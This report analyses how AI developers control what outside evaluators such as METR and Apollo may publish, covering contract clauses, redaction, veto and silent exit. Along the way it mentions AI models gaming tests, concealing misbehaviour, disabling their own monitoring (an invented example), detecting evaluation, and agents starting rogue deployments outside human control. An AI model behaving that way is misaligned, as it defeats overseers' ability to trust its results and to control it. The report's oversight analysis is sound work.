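# Publication Control and Researcher Independence When AI Developers Grant Access

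## What is developer-sponsored research access, and who can control what it finds?

Developer-sponsored research access is when a company that builds AI models lets outside researchers study something the public cannot reach: an unreleased model, the data behind it, internal documents, or the staff who did the work. The company chooses whom to admit and on what terms. Those terms normally include a confidentiality agreement, which forbids the researcher to disclose specified non-public information, and often give the company some right over what the researcher publishes.

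Developers grant this access to outside evaluators, the people or organisations that test a developer's models, or review its claims about risk, without working for it. Examples include the UK government's AI Security Institute; METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents; and Apollo Research, which looks for models that work covertly against their developers' intentions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true (say, the computing power a company reports using in training), from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records and claims that gives other people grounds for relying on them. It found that at the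 end of 2025 most outside work tested what models can do, and far less examined how the companies govern themselves.

Developers have their own reasons to invite scrutiny. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern more bluntly, noting that the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release are employed by a company that is also competing on speed and market position.

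### Why a subscription is not enough

Anyone can pay for a released model and test it, and most evaluators have no better access than that, but it isn't enough to answer some questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what else an evaluator may need. Evaluators may need a reliable version label, because without one a developer could show them one version and sell another. They may also need a copy without safeguards. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know what the model could do if someone got past the refusals needs a version that was never trained to refuse. Other questions require access to the training data. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing graphics in documents, but the result is less impressive if the training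 data contained many similar drawings, and only someone who can search the data can check.

Access also has to come early enough. Evaluators used to receive the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing misses harm that a model does while only the company is using it, as well as weaknesses in the company's monitoring and procedures. The paper's main example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face well before any final checkpoint existed. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, but the point about timing holds anyway.

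But developers want to keep some information secret, which can conflict with what evaluators need. Bucknall and colleagues express this conflict in set notation. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem whenever P_M ∩ R_E is not empty. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M, the information the evaluator wants to keep private and the model's owner requires, is also not empty. Evaluators have reason to keep test questions private, for example, because a developer that sees them can train on them.

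Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the usual way to handle safety information that would help malicious actors or competitors. The company shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The evaluators then know more than they may publish, and someone has to decide what they can disclose.

### Sponsorship in money and sponsorship in access

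The access developers supply varies widely. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as launch candidates. By November 2026, OpenAI was offering more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what its new embedded assessors may receive, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that places six people inside the company for four months.

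Developer-sponsored access may or may not include funding. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units developers use to measure model usage). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which the nonprofit accepts no payment but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

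Refusing a developer's money removes one kind of dependence, but an evaluator may still rely on that developer for access to the model it studies. If a company stops paying a researcher's salary, a foundation can in principle take over, but if OpenAI withdraws one of its unreleased models, nobody else can lend it. Declining payment therefore doesn't settle whether an evaluator is independent. Most research on the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, concerns money, so its findings may not apply to access in the same way.

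### From no review to veto

Pre-publication review is the developer's right to see a draft before the public does. This right is modest by itself. What the developer may do after reading the draft matters more, and the possibilities form a rough scale.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests an unreleased model and writes, "In 200 trials the model switched off its own monitoring software 31 times. It fails this safety test."

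| The developer's right | What it permits | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The developer first sees the report when everyone else does. | The full finding, with numbers and sample transcripts. |
| Notice only | The developer gets the draft some days early and cannot require changes. | The same text, probably with the company's rebuttal on the same morning. |
| Comment | The developer may object, and the evaluator decides what to do about it. | The finding, perhaps with a corrected count and a line recording that the company thinks the test unrealistic. |
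| Delay | The developer may hold the report back for a fixed period. | Nothing for 90 days, then the full finding, about a model already on sale. |
| Redaction | The developer may remove specified information. | "The model fails one of our safety tests." The numbers and transcripts are gone. |
| Approval of the whole text | Nothing appears until the developer accepts every sentence. | "The model usually left its monitoring in place, though we identified areas for improvement." |
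| Veto | The developer may stop publication. | Nothing, and no sign that anyone ran the test. |

Approval rights and a veto both let a developer block a report, but approval rights also let it bargain over the wording. With only a veto, the developer must accept the text or block the whole report, and blocking a report is awkward if word gets out. Approval rights let it ask for one softer sentence at a time, and the evaluator, with months of work at stake, has a reason to agree to each change.

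The order does not hold in every case, because a delay that outlasts the model's commercial life may do more damage than the removal of a paragraph. Some delay has a respectable precedent in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw give the maker time to fix it before announcing it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols.

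Evaluators can most easily publish without developer review when they need nothing from the developer. Of the fifteen evaluation reports listed on METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks three as having no company involvement. All three concern DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Agreements over privileged access tend to give developers a mix of rights over publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies received a courtesy draft one week before publication, explicitly as notice. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But the companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, which made up much of the evidence.

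The effect of a redaction right depends on how much the developer can remove and whether the evaluator may disclose the removal. In the case of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this in a redaction statement, a published note on whether anything is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much, but they cannot check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for the public to rely on opaque judgment. In the invented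 case, a reader told only that the model "fails" cannot tell whether it fails 15 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers report changing none of their conclusions. This is good evidence about this review, but weak evidence about what Anthropic would have done with a harsher one.

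### How a finding can disappear before anyone writes a draft

The 31 failures in the invented case might never have reached a draft if someone had picked a different evaluator. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who enter its offices, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for screening, but the process still lets the company choose who examines it.

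The agreed research question also limits what an evaluator can find. For example, an evaluator can test whether the model disables its monitor only if the question leaves room for that test. According to the plans Mowshowitz quotes, METR may set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards), but the first phase of the work covers only that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will publish some of what it learns, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

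Limiting the scope of access can have the same effect less visibly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's embedded assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argues for interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce can also request more access during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

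During the analysis, the developer may influence what counts as evidence. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the model has been switching off its monitor, Apollo can investigate the claim but cannot yet publish it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

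Draft review comes only after these steps, followed by decisions about when to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, so even a prompt report can describe a model that customers no longer use.

The last influence is the prospect of future access. A developer may have the right of revocation, meaning that it can withdraw access during or after a study. Even if the developer makes no threats, an evaluator may worry about losing future access. METR explains in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the study and smaller decisions, such as how hard to contest redactions.

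### Suppression, selective publication and self-censorship

Suppression, selective publication and self-censorship can each keep an unfavourable result from the public, and arguments about evaluator independence often confuse them. Suppression means using power over publication to block a finding because of what it shows, as when the developer in the invented case vetoes the report. Selective publication means publishing some results and withholding others according to what they show. For example, an evaluator runs five tests, the model passes four, and the published report covers only those four, though every sentence in it may be accurate. Self-censorship can happen without any action by the developer, when the evaluator drops the result or writes "mixed performance" where it had meant "fails" because it hopes to be given access again.

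In its footnote, METR comes close to admitting self-censorship. Its staff sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to their core assessment. Any careful editor might cut such a claim, but METR lists these cuts among the effects of its relationships with companies, along with its efforts to avoid inviting comparisons between them. METR still stands by its conclusions.

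Outsiders find it hard to tell these apart and harder to detect any of them. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts whose terms neither regulators nor the public can see, and that companies sometimes do not name the evaluators they used. They add that public information rarely shows whether negative findings "were softened or withheld". Outsiders often do not even know that a study began. METR (2026) explains that, to protect confidential information, its staff refer to each non-public model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only those working on the evaluation may see what the model writes. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that few people could notice if the project ended without a report.

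Assessments can understate failure rates if they allow silent exit, the right to withdraw without anyone disclosing that the developer took part. Suppose ten developers each submit a model, and the four whose models fail withdraw. The public then reads a truthful report on six models, all of which passed. The published failure rate is zero, although the real rate was 40 per cent, and readers could not work out the real rate from the report. METR's pilot in early 2026 allowed silent exit until a company approved the release of its non-public information. The pilot's report names four participants, and it would have named the same four if a fifth company had joined and silently left.

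A report may also be missing because the test broke, the staff moved on, or the result was too noisy to publish. The small number of known suppression cases is therefore consistent with developers suppressing almost nothing, but also with their suppressing a good deal under contracts that forbid researchers to mention it. A court or a leaker might reveal a vetoed draft, but self-censorship may leave no document at all. The public knows of METR's restraint only because METR chose to disclose it in a footnote.

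## What do AI developers' agreements say about publication?

Few outsiders have seen the contracts between developers and evaluators, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts from the company's agreements with organisations that test models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they leave out a good deal, but they give actual contract wording, which is more useful than a company's summary.

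### OpenAI's contract terms

Under OpenAI's publication clause, the evaluator either keeps the right to use its results for research and academic publication or gets that right back from OpenAI under licence. Where the right is licensed back, OpenAI presumably owns the results. The evaluator's use must be non-commercial and must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also review and approve the text in writing before any publication or disclosure.

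The published clause requires OpenAI to approve the whole text, which puts it near the strict end of the scale from no review to veto. It lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so an evaluator that hears nothing back cannot publish. Other parts of the contracts may include these terms.

The agreement defines confidential information very broadly, to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research, any unreleased model and its outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. For the invented evaluator who found that a model switched off its monitoring software in 31 of 200 trials, the transcripts would be confidential because they are outputs of an unreleased model. The figure of 31 would also be confidential as work product, even though the evaluator designed the test and did the counting.

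Releasing the model only partly loosens these terms. A model's status on the proposed publication date determines whether it counts as non-public, so after a launch, some information that was confidential during testing can stop being confidential. But the definition also includes individual versions and snapshots, and evaluators often test an early checkpoint or a copy without safeguards, which OpenAI may never release. The requirement for written approval also has no exception for models already on sale.

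Another excerpt refers to a "Receiving Party" rather than the "Supplier" named in the publication clause, so it seems to come from a different form of contract. It ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time for a finding about a model that OpenAI may have replaced within months. The excerpt also lets researchers include results from the publicly available version of a model in non-commercial or academic publications, but they need OpenAI's written approval to include results from any other version.

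Researchers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpt has no exception for researchers who report a worrying result to a regulator without being asked, although whistleblower law might provide one.

None of the excerpts deals separately with naming, but an unreleased model is itself confidential information, so an evaluator would need permission to identify it. The excerpts also contain nothing on termination, including when OpenAI may withdraw access and whether an evaluator that loses access halfway through a study may publish what it has.

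### How OpenAI describes its review

OpenAI describes its approval process as a "confidentiality and accuracy review". It supports assessors in publishing more detailed work after this review, and cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular as examples. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to checking for confidential information and errors.

Accuracy can also be a matter of interpretation. If an evaluator has miscounted, both sides can check the logs. But whether a model "fails this safety test" depends on what should count as failure, and a company that considers the test unrealistic could sincerely call that statement inaccurate. A right of approval then lets the company settle in its own favor a disagreement that would otherwise be argued in public.

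Outsiders don't always publish their own account of the work they do for a developer. OpenAI asks subject experts to try its models and answer surveys, then reports their input in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's testing and safeguards. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its methods, then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could at least see that OpenAI and the reviewers had disagreed, though in OpenAI's words.

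OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, as fees, subsidised use of its models or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out paying more for a favourable report, but OpenAI could still choose not to rehire a firm that wrote a harsh one.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish more detail about the tested system, its safeguards, the computing budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities and the checks on whether the result is valid. Results can depend heavily on these details. In one hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent, so a score means little without the budget. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human roughly 13 hours,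 but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

However, these recommendations are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". If the model is unreleased, nearly everything on the list could be confidential under the 2025 terms, so an evaluator could need OpenAI's permission to follow its recommendations.

By October 2026, OpenAI was describing its rights as narrower. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The companies feared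 that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators and whether to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Having employees watch could affect findings before anyone drafts a report, since an engineer may be less frank with a colleague listening.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that reviewers may disclose when it has made large cuts. This would improve on the 2025 wording. But a statement to a reporter doesn't amend a contract, so an evaluator still bound by the older terms would need written approval.

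### The industry's account of its own practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced models, has described how its members use outside assessors. Its report details the expertise assessors need, the access that suits each kind of test and the security they must maintain. It recommends that assessors sign confidentiality agreements and receive "only the minimum information necessary". It also recommends independent judgment and comprehensive reporting of results.

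The report has much less on publication. It doesn't discuss whether a developer may read a draft, change it or block its publication, and a report could meet its description of "comprehensive" even if the developer kept it internal. It lists protocols for sharing findings as future work. Its account of open-ended assessment even allows for internal assessors, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine.

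The forum says it is describing current and emerging practice, and notes that members' approaches often differ. Some members may well give evaluators generous publication rights, but an evaluator negotiating with a member cannot use the report to argue that a veto is unusual. Little had changed by September 2026, when Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

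### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced its own terms on 15 October 2026, two days after the Reuters story. The company gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within them.

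The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes what METR's evaluators may see at Anthropic. The company withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Otherwise, it encourages staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. This is the opposite of the Frontier Model Forum's approach, which gives assessors the minimum they need.

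Anthropic withholds architecture because it considers a leak a serious danger when evaluators also work with other companies, and because the information seldom matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. For similar reasons, the arrangement separates the six from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

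Anthropic grants evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. For narrow studies, Anthropic decides what information the evaluator needs and must approve publication. Evaluators with broader access may publish without approval, subject to redactions, and may say whether they think a redaction was justified. METR's embedded team has these same publication rights and may also state what access it actually received. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic's other partners are still at an early stage, with less information and narrower publication rights. Stan similarly reports that Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

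Suppose METR's team found the invented model switching off its monitor. Anthropic could not stop METR from reporting this, but it could remove the transcripts if it decided they contained something like confidential intellectual property. METR could respond that the removal was unjustified. Readers would then have conflicting opinions from Anthropic and METR about text they could not see. METR might also struggle to explain the dispute. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

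That assessment also raises doubts about how narrow the categories are. Three weeks after the announcement, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the post. This is much wider than a short list of sensitive categories, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. An older agreement may have governed the assessment, METR may have been summarising loosely, or the contract may give Anthropic more power than the announcement suggests. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which might fit a category for intellectual property.

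The October terms are nonetheless better for evaluators than the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report while the company still held a veto, and expected different terms to govern future work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had worked under similar restrictions. 春夏冬 reports that, for a pilot review published in July, Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. But Anthropic could still veto or redact the review.

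### Independence and money at Anthropic

Anthropic also said that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition is easy to apply, but operational independence is harder to judge because an embedded team works in the company's offices, using its hardware and tools. The operational condition makes more sense if it refers to the evaluator's organisation, which should be able to keep operating if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

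The financial condition conflicts with what Anthropic is doing elsewhere. It pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic is paying because neither kind of fund exists yet, and it is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture could survive losing one client, but its evaluation unit might find it harder. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

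### Red-teamers, academics and government testers

OpenAI's excerpts come from agreements on pre-deployment assessment, so they may not apply to everyone who gets special access. OpenAI treats red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, as a separate activity. Red-teamers may sign different terms, and academics who receive access through a research programme may too. Accenture's work with Anthropic includes red-teaming. As a new partner, Accenture presumably needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

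Government institutes have more standing than a nonprofit, but they too may need a developer's cooperation, and a right to publish is of little use to an institute that never receives the model. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* describes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as working through "voluntary agreements" with developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing in September 2026.

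The US government has also kept its rules private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of a new voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Organisations from the left and the right later asked the administration to release it. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the framework lets government testers publish an unfavourable result, or whether the developer can object. Security may justify withholding some test methods, but publishing a rule about who approves a report would not help an attacker.

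### How the arrangements compare

The table ranks the main arrangements by publication control, from strictest to loosest, as far as the evidence allows. The row for Google and Meta is based only on METR's pilot in early 2026, so it may not reflect how they treat other evaluators.

| Arrangement | Developer's power over publication | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk report reviews under the earlier terms | Veto, and redaction of any part | Statements by Jurkovic and colleagues; 春夏冬 on SecureBio |
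| OpenAI: pre-deployment assessments, 2025 terms | Written approval of the whole text | Contract excerpts from OpenAI |
| Anthropic: narrow studies and new partners | Approval before publication | Descriptions in 春夏冬 and Stan |
| Anthropic: METR's November 2026 assessment | Redaction of any non-public information, which METR may disclose | Redaction statement by METR |
| Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI: METR's pilot | Redaction, with METR stating whether the missing information mattered to its conclusions | Redaction statement by METR |
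| OpenAI: position in October 2026 | Removal of secret details, with large cuts open to disclosure | Company statement in Stan |
| Anthropic: embedded METR team, as announced | Redaction within set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Descriptions in EconoTimes and 春夏冬 |
| US voluntary framework | Unknown | The government has withheld the text, according to Axios and Semafor |

None of the company rows is based on a complete public contract. Only the OpenAI row includes contract wording, in excerpts, and the others rely on what a company or an evaluator chose to describe. These descriptions mostly cover who can remove what, with little about what happens if the two sides disagree about a deadline or a company ends the work early.

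Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the agreement itself is confidential. An evaluator bound by them may be unable to tell readers that OpenAI approved its report, unless OpenAI allows it or has already disclosed the approval requirement. Before relying on a report, readers would want to know whether the developer could have stopped it, and the evaluator may not be free to tell them.

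## What has happened to evaluators' findings under these agreements?

METR often discloses what power a developer had over a report, so its reports are the best-documented series of findings published under these agreements. The table covers its main reports from August 2025 to November 2026. Nearly all of the information comes from METR, which is an interested party because it signed the agreements and needs further access. However, METR's account includes several admissions that reflect badly on it.

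| Report | What the developer could do | What stayed private | What METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Approve the text | Details of OpenAI's assurances, long extracts of the model's reasoning, background on an interim report | No catastrophic risk of three kinds, with test results |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Withhold internal evidence | Technical passages, and Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist | Agreement that risk was low, with 12 issues |
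| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approve the text | Some details behind OpenAI's assurances | Low risk, with a summary of the assurances |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Withhold internal evidence | Five passages of Anthropic's report | Agreement that risk was very low, with criticism of the argument |
| Anthropic's argument on automated research, May 2026 | Withhold internal evidence | Internal tests, monitoring and survey data | Agreement with the conclusion, but not with the case for it |
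| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise non-public information, or leave silently | Supporting details that METR judged less important | Small rogue deployments were plausible |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the text | No itemised list | Frequent cheating, and no reliable measure of ability |
| Summaries for three Claude models, September to November 2026 | Edit the draft, with METR signing off the result | The original drafts | Short findings on each model's abilities |
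| Anthropic's misalignment argument, 20 October 2026 | Veto or redact | Nothing | The whole review, after minor edits |
| Anthropic's research speed-up, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress at about twice the earlier rate |

### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR had four weeks before GPT-5's release to test whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, spread and survive outside human control, or mislead researchers on a large scale. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR notes in Longterm Wiki's copy of *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* that this was not true of any other report on its website. Lawyers might check only for confidential information, but a communications team normally works to protect the company's image.

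Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist is the most important of these because it covered things METR couldn't observe, such as whether OpenAI's training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances as well as its own tests. METR could see whether and how heavily OpenAI hedged its answers, but readers had to rely on a summary.

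METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, includes a forecast that rests partly on information readers can't check. The forecast was for the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that OpenAI's models would complete half the time by April 2026. METR's worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it treated 20 hours as an upper bound, which it still judged too low for the catastrophes it was considering. The report also has a table of OpenAI's assurances, which METR warned it had not verified. On whether the assumptions behind the upper bound were reasonable, the table records only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

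The requirement for OpenAI's approval was unique among METR's reports in August 2025, but it applied again to the Codex-Max report in November and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation the following June. In a footnote to the June evaluation, METR (2026) explained that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI seems to have honoured the understanding, but METR would have had little recourse if it hadn't.

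The published findings were unflattering. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the tasks ruled out. The cheating made the main measurement unreliable. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

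METR drew a fairly favourable conclusion about OpenAI from this, reasoning that a company whose monitoring catches overt misbehaviour would probably notice worse tendencies too. That explanation matters because a suspicious reader might wonder why bad news about the model came with good news about its maker. METR added that better behaviour from future models might mean only that they had learned to evade detection. Testers could not rule that out without deep access to OpenAI's systems.

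### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models pose little risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report and the version it planned to release, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged them on four criteria and found them reasonable.

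Only two of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They removed an estimate of how much more computing went into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR had recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. Anthropic instead told readers that it had shown the information to METR, and METR accepted this. METR also published the questions on its assurance checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

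An earlier draft of METR's review, which Anthropic read, contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had revised its own report to address many of the issues and had answered others directly, and that some of the issues in the final review were new. Review is supposed to lead to corrections like these, but readers of the final version couldn't tell which issues Anthropic had fixed and which METR had dropped because of Anthropic's answers.

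METR's later practice dealt with much of this problem. In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It recommended the review of the original version. METR's main criticism was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could tell when it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. For this work, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

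In May, METR again published two reviews, this time of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Its review of the original argument was harsher. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

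Anthropic's argument had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on the survey, internal tests and internal monitoring, none of which the public could see. METR notes in its updated review that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A redaction statement covers only material removed from a document, so it can be accurate even when the document never included important evidence.

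### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

The Frontier Risk Report also appeared in May 2026. None of the four participating companies had a right to approve it, but they did control which non-public information it could include. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what could be disclosed. METR then wrote the public report in its own words, within those limits.

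METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would be very hard to stop. It stated at the top of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR itself decided what was important, and it acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims and that it did not mention each removal.

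METR's restraint over redactions, unflattering claims and comparisons between companies also favoured the participants. Outsiders cannot estimate the combined effect of these choices, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The pilot also allowed silent exit, which can distort a published rate even if only some of the companies with problems leave. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at four of them, a rate of 40 per cent. Two of the four then leave. The report covers eight companies, of which two have serious problems, so the published rate is 25 per cent. More generally, if *k* of *N* companies have serious problems and *s* of those *k* leave, the published rate is

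(*k* − *s*) / (*N* − *s*)

and the true rate is *k* / *N*. The published rate is always lower if at least one company has no serious problems.

Departures can also make an industry look less safe than it is. If two companies without serious problems had left instead, perhaps because their lawyers were nervous, the published rate would have been 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. Readers don't know whether anyone left, or why. Disclosing only the number of departures would help a good deal, because a reader who knew that two unnamed companies had left could work out that between 2 and 4 of the original ten had serious problems. With so few frontier developers, however, people might guess which ones had left.

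METR's pilot asked whether AI agents in the industry could start a rogue deployment and how robust they could make it. Unlike a rate, the answer depends heavily on the worst case, which a single company's silent exit could remove entirely. There is no evidence that any company left. METR offered the option to leave silently partly to maintain good relationships with the companies, and perhaps fewer would have joined without it.

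### Summaries that Anthropic could edit

The pilot's terms did not become the standard for all of METR's work. In September 2026, METR contributed a short summary of its findings to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) says it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR describes the same process for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later (METR, 2026) and for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (METR, 2026). METR's June summary for Mythos 5 has no opening note about who could edit it (METR, 2026).

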